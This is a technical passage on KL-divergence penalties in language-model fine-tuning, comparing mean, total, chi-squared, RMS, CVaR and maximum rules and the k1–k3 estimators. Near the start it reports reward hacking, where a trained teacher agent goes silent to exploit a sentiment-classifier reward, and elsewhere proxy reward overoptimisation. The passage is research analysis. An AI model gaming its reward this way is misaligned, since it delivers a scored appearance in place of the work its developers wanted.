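More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The penalty also doesn't depend on how long the agent acts afterwards, because the agent incurs it at the switch and the imitator then predicts more of the same behavior. The mean penalty over positions would therefore go to zero as the episode got longer.

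Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B as the reference model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They built the policy so that its total divergence over a 256-token episode could not exceed 10 or 20 nats, instead of using an ordinary penalty.

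With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so most of the divergence came from the first few replies. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy with moderate success. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

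They also lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget, which lowered the mean divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. They conclude that developers should consider total rather than per-token divergence. This is good evidence against using the mean, but the runs with a fixed total show that the sum also has a weakness, because it measures the divergence needed to enter a bad pattern, not how long the pattern lasts.

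The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and scored well, but the experiment did not test the theorem's further claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because it maximizes reward. Real language models are also very different from the ideal imitator in the proof.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model rather than replacing KL with total variation (TV). A limit of 0.1 on the TV between whole-response distributions lets an event's probability rise from zero to 10%, whereas any finite KL divergence, with the fine-tuned model first, keeps it at zero. Their reference model would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about the people, and would use the remaining probability to ask for help. A fine-tuned model close to this cautious reference would be at least as close to the people, but nobody has a practical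 way to build the reference.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another response is to keep the reference model and penalize large probability ratios more heavily. Where KL averages the log ratio, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(P \parallel Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right] - 1.$$

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1.2% gives a KL divergence of 0.1 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 142. A chi-squared limit of 0.1 would hold the probability to about 0.03%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the limits also behave differently as events get rarer. The highest probability that a chi-squared limit allows shrinks with the square root of the event's original probability, while the highest that a KL limit allows shrinks only logarithmically.

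Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee about true reward from this. Suppose that the proxy reward $U$ and the true reward $V$ have a correlation of $r > 0$ under the reference model, with standard deviations $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$. Write $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ for the changes in their means after training. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(P\parallel Q)}\right).$$

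The mean of any score can change by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times its standard deviation under the reference model. With $r = 0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a policy that gains one standard deviation in proxy reward must therefore gain at least half a standard deviation in true reward. In the $x^{-3}$ example above, a chi-squared limit of 0.1 would keep the rise in the mean below 0.28, whereas a tiny KL limit allowed a rise of 15. With a tail of $x^{-2}$, the standard deviation is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

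In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. It scored the reference model at 16.37, the policy with a chi-squared penalty at 16.94, the one with a KL penalty at 16.81 and the one without a penalty at 9.16. Almost all the benefit came from having some penalty, and the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread of the KL results across random seeds (0.27).

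Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference when they made the reward heavy-tailed by raising the proxy scores to powers of 6, 8 and 10 while keeping their signs. They compared KL with other Rényi divergences, a family in which order 1 is KL, order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$ and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. They proved that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on a divergence of any order above 1 bounds the rise in average reward. In the experiment, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under KL, but levelled off under orders 2 to 10. However, they set $\beta = 1$ for every order, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. The higher orders therefore also imposed a stronger penalty, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's strength from that of its shape.

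Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO compares the two responses' values of $\log z$, where $z$ is the fine-tuned model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL together. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal policy under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by at most about $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding chi-squared lowers that limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R/\beta = 10$, the limit falls from about 22,000 to 11.

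Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to match a given good policy depends on how well the reference model's samples cover that policy. The amount DPO needs can depend on how well they cover the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so DPO is more exposed to errors about unfamiliar responses.

The tighter limit also restricts useful changes. With a factor of 11 for a whole response, the log ratios of its tokens can add up to at most 2.4 nats. In the swapping experiments on AIME 2024, recovering SimpleRL's improvement took an average of 38 changed tokens per response. Dividing 2.4 nats among 38 tokens would leave about 0.06 nats for each. A smaller $\beta$ loosens the limit, but allowing a total of 20 nats would require $R/\beta$ to be in the hundreds of millions.

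Chi-squared over whole responses also fails to single out isolated large changes. It is 147 for the token that rises from 0.7% to certainty, but about 21,000 for the thousand choices that shift from 50–50 to 55–45, because the factors $1+\chi^2$ multiply across independent positions. Summing the chi-squared values from each position instead still gives 147 for the single large change, but only 10 for the diffuse drift.

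## Root mean square, quantile, CVaR and maximum

A chi-squared penalty replaces the KL divergence. A developer can instead keep the KL divergence at each position and combine the values with a rule that gives large ones more weight than a mean does.

Take one response with $T$ positions and per-token divergences $d_1,\dots,d_T$, none of them negative. A rule turns them into one number. The derivative of that number with respect to $d_t$ is the weight of position $t$: how fast the penalty falls when training reduces the divergence there. A position with zero weight gets no correction from the penalty, however far it has moved. (These weights hold the response fixed. In reinforcement learning, training also changes which contexts the model reaches.)

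### Formulas and weights

| Rule | Formula | Weight of position $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac1T\sum_t d_t$ | $1/T$ |
| Root mean square (RMS) | $\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t d_t^2}$ | $d_t/(T\cdot\mathrm{RMS})$ |
| Quantile at level $1-\alpha$ | Smallest value that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the $d_t$ do not exceed | 1 at the position with that value, 0 elsewhere |
| CVaR of the worst share $\alpha$ | Average of the largest $\alpha T$ values | $1/(\alpha T)$ for those values, 0 elsewhere |
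| Soft maximum at temperature $\tau$ | $\tau\log\left(\frac1T\sum_t e^{d_t/\tau}\right)$ | $e^{d_t/\tau}/\sum_s e^{d_s/\tau}$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t d_t$ | 1 at the largest value, 0 elsewhere |

Under RMS, a position's weight is proportional to its divergence. This is a bigger change from the mean than it may seem, because KL already grows roughly as the square of a small shift in probability. Shifting an even choice to 55–45 gives a KL of 0.005 nats and shifting it to 60–40 gives 0.020, so doubling the shift quadruples the KL. If the penalty also squares the KL values, doubling the shift multiplies the squared value by sixteen. For total variation (TV), Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathrm{TV}^2\le\frac12\mathrm{KL}$ at each position, so limiting the mean KL also limits the RMS of the TV values.

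The quantile, which finance calls value at risk, is awkward to train with. Only the position at the threshold has any weight, and as soon as training lowers its divergence, another position takes its place. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) notes that quantiles are usually neither smooth nor convex, which makes them very hard to minimize.

CVaR appears to need the quantile first, in order to know which values to average. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this:

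$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{c}\left[\,c+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\,d_t-c)\right].$$

As $c$ rises, the first term grows at a rate of 1, while the second shrinks at a rate equal to the number of positions with values above $c$ divided by $\alpha T$. The expression reaches its minimum where these rates balance, which happens when $\alpha T$ positions have values above $c$, so the minimizing $c$ is the quantile. There, the expression equals $c$ plus the average amount by which those positions exceed it, which is the average of the worst $\alpha T$ values. A training program can therefore adjust $c$ as one more parameter instead of sorting the positions. The expression is also convex in $c$, so the search for $c$ cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

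Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a continuous distribution of losses, but a response has a finite number of positions, often with tied values. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to such cases. For example, the worst 5% of a 30-token response is one and a half positions, so the minimization formula gives the second-largest value half the weight of the largest.

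The soft maximum is known as entropic risk in finance, and Li, Beirami and colleagues call it a tilted loss. At a high temperature it is close to the mean plus the variance divided by $2\tau$. As the temperature falls, it rises or stays the same, and it approaches the maximum. Li, Beirami and colleagues show that at low temperatures the curvature of the loss grows in proportion to $1/\tau$, so training may need smaller steps. Some versions of the formula, usually called LogSumExp, leave out the factor $1/T$, which adds $\tau\log T$ to the result. This makes no difference to training if all responses have the same length, but otherwise it gives a long response a larger penalty than a short one even if neither has changed.

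Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe a representation that connects four of these rules. Suppose we choose non-negative weights that sum to 1 to maximize the weighted average of the $d_t$. If the weights must all be equal, the result is the mean. If no weight may exceed $1/(\alpha T)$, it is CVaR. With no further restriction, it is the maximum. The soft maximum also allows any such weights, but subtracts from the average $\tau$ times their KL divergence from equal weights. The four rules therefore differ in how strongly they restrict or penalize unequal weights.

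### Three profiles with the same mean

Suppose three fine-tuned models each produce a response of 1,000 positions, with the following divergences from the reference model:

- Profile A has 0.021 nats at every position, about what it costs to shift an even choice to 60–40.
- Profile B has 2 nats at ten positions and 0.001 at the rest. A position reaches 2 nats if the fine-tuned model always chooses a token that had a probability of 13.5%.
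- Profile C has 20 nats at one position and 0.001 at the rest. Here the fine-tuned model always chooses a token that had a probability of about two in a billion.

The mean is about 0.021 nats in all three.

| Rule | A | B | C | Weight of each 2-nat position in B | Weight of the 20-nat position in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| RMS | 0.021 | 0.200 | 0.632 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
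| 95th percentile | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.021 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Soft maximum, $\tau=1$ | 0.021 | 0.063 | 13.1 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| Maximum | 0.021 | 2 | 20 | 1 for one of the ten | 1 |

The 95th percentile is 21 times lower for B and C than for A, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the two profiles with large spikes are safer. C's 95th percentile would still be 0.001 if its spike were 200 nats. The 99th percentile also misses the spikes, because even in B only 1% of the positions lie above it.

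CVaR detects the spikes but gives B and C the same value. In both profiles the worst 50 positions contain about 20 nats in total. CVaR is the mean over those positions, so it doesn't depend on how the total is distributed among them. Reducing the share from 5% to 1% doesn't separate the profiles either, since the worst ten positions average 2 nats in both. At 0.5% the values differ, with 2 nats for B and 4 for C.

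In the model trained with SimpleRL, for example, fewer than 2% of positions changed noticeably. The worst 5% of positions therefore includes practically all of those, so the CVaR over that 5% is about twenty times the mean. Penalizing this CVaR would affect the changed positions in much the same way as penalizing the mean with a $\beta$ twenty times as large. CVaR gives the largest changes more weight than the other changes only if it averages over a share of positions smaller than the fraction that changed.

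RMS separates B from C, though less sharply than the maximum. If a fixed total is split equally among $k$ positions and the rest are near zero, RMS is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Going from ten spikes to one therefore multiplies RMS by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and the maximum by 10.

The soft maximum is near the mean for B and much nearer the maximum for C, because a single position dominates the sum of exponentials only if its divergence exceeds roughly $\tau\log T$, which is 6.9 nats here. For a single 2-nat position to stand out among a thousand, the temperature would have to be below about 0.29. For B, the soft maximum is 0.023 at a temperature of 10, 0.063 at 1 and 1.54 at 0.1. The temperature therefore also determines how large a change must be before the rule reacts strongly to it, which a developer choosing it may not realize.

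Response length affects the rules differently. Adding 9,000 positions at 0.001 nats to profile C lowers the mean from 0.021 to 0.003. CVaR of the worst 5% falls by an even larger factor, from 0.401 to 0.041, because the tail now has 500 positions instead of 50. RMS falls from 0.632 to 0.200 and the soft maximum from 13.1 to 10.8, while the maximum stays at 20. Averaging a fixed number of the largest values, say the top 50, would prevent this drop in CVaR, but the penalty would then cover a smaller share of the positions in a long response.

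None of the rules depends on the order of the positions, so ten large changes in a row, which might ruin a whole phrase, give the same result as ten scattered ones.

### Which changes the reward makes worthwhile

A, B and C have the same mean, so under a mean penalty only the reward distinguishes them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives an example from training without an answer key, where a response earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common answer among the model's own samples. The paper argues that the usual summed penalty encourages the model to change only the few answer tokens. Each changed position adds to the penalty, and changing the reasoning as well would add to it at many more positions without affecting the reward.

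The argument is based on the number of token positions and leaves out the size of the change at each one. A large change to a three-token answer can incur a larger penalty than small changes to hundreds of reasoning tokens. The conclusion holds if changing the answer tokens gains more reward per nat of divergence than changing the reasoning tokens, which is plausible when the reward depends only on the answer. RMS or the maximum would penalize a large change to the answer relatively more. That might improve the reasoning, or it might just stop the model from learning.

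### Orderings and the guarantees they give

For non-negative values, the following inequalities always hold:

$$\text{mean}\le\text{RMS}\le\max,\qquad \text{mean}\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\max,$$

$$\text{mean}\le\text{soft maximum}\le\max,\qquad \text{quantile}\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

RMS is at least the mean because its square equals the squared mean plus the variance. CVaR and the soft maximum are at least the mean because equal weights are among the weights they allow. The quantile can be above or below the mean. In profile B, the 95th percentile is far below the mean. If 6% of positions had a divergence of 1 nat and the rest had none, the 95th percentile would be 1 nat and the mean would be 0.06 nats.

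There are also bounds in the other direction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\frac{\text{mean}}{\alpha},\qquad \max\le\sqrt{T}\cdot\mathrm{RMS},\qquad \max\le\text{soft maximum}+\tau\log T.$$

A mean of 0.021 therefore implies that the CVaR of the worst 5% is at most 0.42. Profiles B and C are both close to that limit, which also shows why CVaR cannot distinguish them.

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 0.1 nats on one of the rules for a response of 1,000 positions. The limit allows at most the following.

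| Rule with a limit of 0.1 nats | Largest divergence at one position | Largest total over the response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| RMS | 3.2 | 100 |
| 95th percentile | No limit | No limit |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 5 | 100 |
| Soft maximum, $\tau=1$ | 4.7 | 100 |
| Maximum | 0.1 | 100 |

The middle column varies widely, while the last is the same for every rule except the quantile. A response with 0.1 nats at every position meets all six limits and has a total of 100 nats. At the same numerical limit, therefore, the rules that emphasize large values control the total no better than the mean does, and the total determines how far the probabilities of whole responses can move. These rules can control the total in practice only if the developer chooses a much lower limit, which restricts the large changes even more.

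### The four axioms of coherent risk measures

Finance has long used quantiles to decide how much capital a bank should hold against losses, and the weaknesses of that practice led to a theory of what a risk measure should satisfy. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. (The word has nothing to do with coherent text.) Restated for a rule $\rho$ applied to two lists of divergences, $d$ and $e$, over the same positions, they are:

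- Monotonicity: if $d_t\le e_t$ at every position, then $\rho(d)\le\rho(e)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant $c$ at every position adds $c$ to the result.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every value by $\lambda\ge 0$ multiplies the result by $\lambda$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(d+e)\le\rho(d)+\rho(e)$.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
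|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RMS | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft maximum | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The quantile is not subadditive. For example, let $d$ have 1 nat at 40 of the 1,000 positions and $e$ have 1 nat at 40 others, with zero everywhere else. The 95th percentile of each is zero, because only 4% of positions exceed zero. Their sum has 1 nat at 8% of the positions, so its 95th percentile is 1. Föllmer and Weber use the same construction for financial losses, where two bets can each have a loss too rare to raise the quantile, but together have losses frequent enough to raise it. They also report that CVaR, which is subadditive, is the smallest convex risk measure that never falls below the quantile, among those that depend only on the distribution of values.

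RMS is not translation invariant. Adding 1 nat at every position of profile B raises its RMS from 0.20 to 1.04, not to 1.20. The soft maximum is not positively homogeneous. Doubling every divergence in B raises its soft maximum from 0.063 to 0.430, a nearly sevenfold increase. Since doubling B is the same as adding B to itself, this example also shows that the soft maximum is not subadditive. It is still convex, meaning its value for the average of two profiles is at most the average of its values for the two.

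Monotonicity is essential when training a language model, because without it the model could reduce its penalty by moving further from the reference at some position. All six rules are monotonic for divergences computed over the full vocabulary, which are never negative. RMS is no longer monotonic if the training program uses the log ratio of the sampled token, because that ratio can be negative and squaring removes the sign. A token whose probability fell would then be penalized as if it had risen.

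Under a translation-invariant rule, adding a constant to every divergence raises the penalty by that constant. For a smooth rule, this is equivalent to having weights that always add up to 1. Under RMS, the weights add up to the mean divided by the RMS, which is only 0.033 in profile C. If every position in C drifts by a further 0.01 nats, the mean rises by 0.01 but the RMS rises by only 0.0004. So when one position has a large spike, RMS barely penalizes further drift spread across all positions. Penalizing the mean of the squares, without the square root, avoids this interaction because each position's weight is then $2d_t/T$, whatever the other positions do.

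Positive homogeneity matters less. Föllmer and Weber regard it as questionable even in finance, since it implies that a position acceptable at one size is acceptable at any size. Without it, a soft maximum penalty with a fixed temperature behaves differently as divergences grow during training. It works like the mean early on, when every divergence is much smaller than $\tau$, and like the maximum if some divergences later grow well beyond $\tau\log T$. A developer might want this change, but the $\beta$ that suited the early phase may be much too strong later. The temperature also has to change if someone measures divergence in bits instead of nats.

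Subadditivity is hard to apply directly, because the divergences from two rounds of training don't simply add up. Convexity is more relevant. KL is convex, so if two models' next-token distributions are averaged, the KL divergence of the average from the reference is at most the average of the two divergences. If the rule for combining tokens is also monotone and convex, the averaged model's penalty is no higher than the average of the two penalties, as long as the contexts are the same. The quantile doesn't guarantee this. Two models that each change a different 4% of positions both have a 95th percentile divergence of zero, but their average changes 8% of positions and has a 95th percentile above zero. The benefit of convexity is limited, because a neural network's probabilities are not a convex function of its parameters, and training can get stuck under any of the rules.

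CVaR satisfies all four coherence axioms but gives profiles B and C the same value, so a coherent rule can still fail to distinguish changes that a developer cares about.

### Free drift below the threshold

A more serious problem is that CVaR and the quantile give some positions zero weight, so divergence there can increase without raising the penalty. Suppose that 50 positions of a response have a divergence of 0.4 nats each and the other 950 have 0.001. CVaR of the worst 5% is 0.4, and the total is about 21 nats. If each of the 950 rises to 0.39 nats, which is enough to shift a 50–50 choice to 91–9, CVaR is still 0.4 but the total is about 390 nats.

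A CVaR penalty does not offset any reward the model gains from those 950 changes, however large $\beta$ is, because $\beta$ multiplies a weight of zero. The drift is penalized only when these positions reach the threshold and enter the tail, whereas the mean would have penalized every step. If the CVaR penalty then pushes the tail down, the threshold falls with it, and a large share of the positions will probably plateau at nearly the same moderate divergence.

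Small changes spread across many tokens made little difference to accuracy in the swapping experiments on mathematics problems. But nothing in those models' training favored small changes over large ones. A CVaR penalty does, so the sparse pattern found in models trained without one may not persist.

A quantile penalty doesn't penalize changes on either side of its threshold. If the penalty is on the 95th percentile, positions below the threshold can drift up to it, and the 5% that diverge most can move any distance. This favors concentrating changes in the positions that the penalty doesn't cover, which might be useful for some purposes. Recovering SimpleRL's improvement on AIME 2024 took changes to only 3.9% of the base model's tokens, and the penalty could allow all of those changes while holding the other positions close to the reference model. But it would also allow a short enough burst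 of gibberish.

Adding the mean back is a partial remedy. In a 1,000-token response, half the mean plus half the CVaR of the worst 5% gives each position in the tail a weight of 0.0105 and every other position a weight of 0.0005. Small changes outside the tail then add to the penalty, though a tail position still has 21 times the weight. Such mixtures remain coherent and belong to a family that Föllmer and Weber describe, known in finance as spectral risk measures. The same reasoning applies to a test that limits both the maximum and the mean.

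### Selecting tokens by quantile and CVaR

*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applied both tail rules to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, but used them on each token's loss or entropy instead of its divergence. The method first scores whole sequences using only the model's first layers, to save compute, and discards the lowest-scoring ones. It then scores the remaining tokens and trains only on those above a quantile. One version scores tokens by their training loss, which makes the objective a CVaR of the loss. The other scores them by entropy and uses the quantile only to select the tokens whose loss is averaged.

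They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At 350 million, the method reached a target loss with up to 22.5% less computation than standard training. At 124 million, average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 39.4% for the loss version and 39.0% for the entropy version, compared with 38.5% for standard training. Training was no faster, because current hardware handles irregular selections of tokens poorly. The smallest model took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach the target loss, compared with 5.3 hours for standard training.

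The "tail" in ESLM includes most of the tokens. Bal and colleagues found the best balance at confidence levels of 0.1 to 0.2, which in their notation means keeping the top 80 to 90% of tokens at the selection step. The result therefore supports ignoring the easiest tokens, but it provides little evidence about concentrating on the worst 5%.

More importantly, ESLM's scores measure how hard a token is to predict, not how far a model has moved from a reference. Leaving out small values is much safer in ESLM than it would be in a divergence penalty. Nothing in ESLM's training objective pushes the loss of an omitted easy token back up, but the reward may well increase a small divergence that a CVaR penalty omits.

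In one extension that does involve KL, Bal and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter student to match a smaller teacher, computing the KL divergence between their predictions only at selected tokens. The student reached the same loss as with standard training using 34% less computation. But they selected tokens using the student's own scores, not the size of the divergence.

### The missing direct comparison

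No published study appears to have compared several of these rules for combining per-token divergence from a reference by fine-tuning the same model with each. The conclusions from profiles A, B and C are therefore mathematical. They show which changes each rule penalizes, but not which rule produces the best model.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a CVaR penalty. During supervised fine-tuning, the method ranks the tokens in a batch by KL divergence from the reference model and separately by the fine-tuned model's entropy. It then averages the KL penalty over only the tokens in the top share of either ranking. Without the entropy ranking, this would be a CVaR over the batch. About half of the selected tokens are in the top share of both rankings, which implies that roughly a quarter are selected only for their entropy.

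They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 mathematics examples and report better results on every benchmark than with penalties applied to all tokens. But their method also stops training the model to imitate the example text at the selected tokens, so the improvement could come from either the different penalty or the change in training signal.

The ablations are not much clearer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the KL penalty lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 47.2% to 42.2%, but removing an entropy bonus as well brought it back up to 45.0%. The value of the penalty apparently depends on what else is in the objective, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

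*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead multiplies the KL term at each position by a weight that rises with the reference model's certainty there, so the fine-tuned model can explore more freely where the reference model was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty on tasks that involve adding long numbers. The weights depend on the context, not the divergence, so the rule is still a weighted mean and does not single out large changes.

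Liu and colleagues concentrate the penalty on positions where the fine-tuned model is uncertain, while *Ignore the KL Penalty!* relaxes it where the reference model is uncertain. Both report improvements, but on different tasks and with different kinds of training, so neither result supports a general rule about which positions should get more weight.

A fair comparison of the rules would also need a separate $\beta$ for each. With the same $\beta$, the penalty on profile C would be almost a thousand times as large under the maximum as under the mean, so an experiment would mostly measure the effect of the penalty's strength. The experimenter could tune each $\beta$ until the runs reached the same reward, and then compare the total divergence, the largest changes and the quality of the text.

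## Estimating a tail from sampled tokens

The examples so far treated the per-token divergence $d_t$ as known, but many training programs have only the generated token's log ratio, which is a noisy estimate of $d_t$. The noise largely cancels in a mean over many tokens, but a maximum or a CVaR selects the largest estimates, which are often just the noisiest ones.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

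Suppose that model $p$ generated token $y$, and that $q$ is the model to compare it with. In RLHF, $p$ is the fine-tuned model and $q$ the reference. In a trust-region method, $p$ is the version of the policy that generated the data and $q$ is the current version. With $\ell = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, the three common estimates of $\mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q)$ are

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

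The first, k1, is the log ratio itself. The other two come from Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). k3 adds $q(y)/p(y)-1$ to k1. This extra term averages to zero over tokens generated by $p$, and it keeps the estimate from being negative.

In the tablet example, the fine-tuned model generates the token and the true divergence is 0.79 nats:

| Token generated | How often | k1 | k2 | k3 |
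|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 60% | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| food | 10% | 0.11 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| wine | 30% | 3.40 | 5.78 | 2.43 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.79 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that their averages equal the true value. k2 is biased, although the bias is small when the two models are close. None of the individual values is anywhere near 0.79. In simulations, Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that k2 has a smaller error than k1 in small samples and a larger one in big samples, where the bias dominates.

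k3 usually varies less than k1, but not always. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that its variance can be unbounded. The trouble comes from tokens that $p$ rarely generates and $q$ often would. If the two columns of the tablet example are swapped, so that fine-tuning nearly removes "wine", k3 is 25.6 on the rare occasions when the model generates that word. Its standard deviation is then 2.5 nats, against 0.4 for k1.

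The estimates are also unbiased only for tokens that $p$ generated, as PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for one implementation, states. If the reference model had written the text in the tablet example, k3 would average 0.11, which is neither of the two KL divergences (0.79 and 0.32). Inverting the ratio also biases the estimate. The formulas in *SeRL* (2025), a paper on self-play training, swap the two models, perhaps by mistake. On the fine-tuned model's own tokens, that version of k3 would average 7.7.

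### Gradients of the estimates

An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong penalty. The divergence is an average over tokens that the policy generates, so training can lower it by changing each token's log ratio or how often the policy generates each token. The gradient accounts for only the log ratios if a program adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, and only the frequencies if the program subtracts the estimate from the reward.

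For k1, the part of the gradient that comes from the log ratios averages to zero, so k1 gives the correct gradient in the reward but only noise in the loss. For k3 in the loss, Tang and Munos show that the average gradient at a position is that of $\mathrm{KL}(q\parallel p)$, with the reference model first. For k3 in the reward, a short calculation gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\parallel p)$. The second term has the wrong sign, so this penalty partly rewards the policy for lowering the probability of tokens that are likely under the reference model.

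Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination.

| Estimate and placement | What it penalizes at one position | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL with the fine-tuned model first | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing, on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | That KL minus the KL with the reference first | Partial or complete collapse |
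| k3 in the loss | KL with the reference model first | Stable |

Of the two stable combinations, putting k1 in the reward gave better models. With $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. When the training data came from older versions of the policy, all four gradients were biased, but the same two combinations remained stable.

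GRPO uses k3 in the loss, so the penalty it applies has a different shape from the one in its formula. In the tablet example, the correct gradient pushes the score of "wine" down with a force of 0.78, while k3 in the loss gives 0.29 on average. If "wine" had started at one in a million instead of 1%, the two forces would be 2.7 and 0.30. GRPO's penalty therefore hardly depends on how unlikely a promoted token was, even though the usual KL direction penalizes promotions of unlikely tokens most. Verma reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO has this problem and advises putting the KL term in the reward.

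k2 gives the correct gradient at a single position when a program differentiates it, despite its biased value. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. Even this omits something in a whole response, because an early token can lead to contexts where the divergence is larger. k1 in the reward includes that effect, provided that each token also takes the blame for the log ratios after it.

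These results concern sums and means. k2's gradient is correct only because every sampled token contributes to the average. If a CVaR penalty keeps only the positions with the largest k2 values, its choice of positions depends on which tokens the model happened to draw, so the average gradient no longer matches the gradient of the true divergences in the tail.

### Why an unbiased estimate misleads about a tail

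Suppose an update lowers a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The KL divergence, with the earlier policy first, is only 0.0014 nats. The earlier policy generates that token about once in a thousand draws, and k3 is then 1.40 and k2 is 2.65. In the other draws, both are nearly zero.

Now suppose a response has 10,000 positions, and at each one a change of this size affects one rare token, which can differ between positions. Suppose also that the earlier policy generated the affected token at ten of these positions.

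| Rule | Exact KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0027 | 0.0014 |
| RMS | 0.0014 | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| 99th percentile | 0.0014 | −0.0009 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.0014 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Maximum | 0.0014 | 2.30 | 2.65 | 1.40 |

k3 gets the mean right and the maximum wrong by a factor of a thousand. The model changed equally little everywhere, but the estimates show ten alarming spikes. More data doesn't help, since a longer response would have more spikes of the same height.

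With the contexts held fixed, Jensen's inequality implies that any convex rule applied to unbiased estimates gives, on average, at least the result it would give for the true values. RMS, CVaR, the soft maximum and the maximum are convex, so they err upwards on average with k1 or k3. The quantile isn't convex and can err in either direction, and here it is far too low.

The estimates can also rank changes in the wrong order. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The true divergence is at least 0.18 nats, more than a hundred times that of the rare token above. But when the model generates this token, which it nearly always does, k2 is only 0.023, so a filter on k2 would pass this large change while flagging the rare token's harmless one.

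*Trust Region Masking* (Li et al.) recommends k2 for a maximum and k3 for an average when the full distributions aren't available. The advice on averages is sound, because k3 is unbiased. The paper prefers k2 for a maximum because it gives the same value for a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall, whereas k3 gives 6.7 for the rise and 1.4 for the fall. But this symmetry doesn't reduce the noise. One of the paper's experiments discards any response with a position above 0.05 nats. If every position had the harmless change described above, this rule would discard the same 63% of 1,000-token responses with either k2 or k3, although the true divergence is nowhere above 0.0014 nats.

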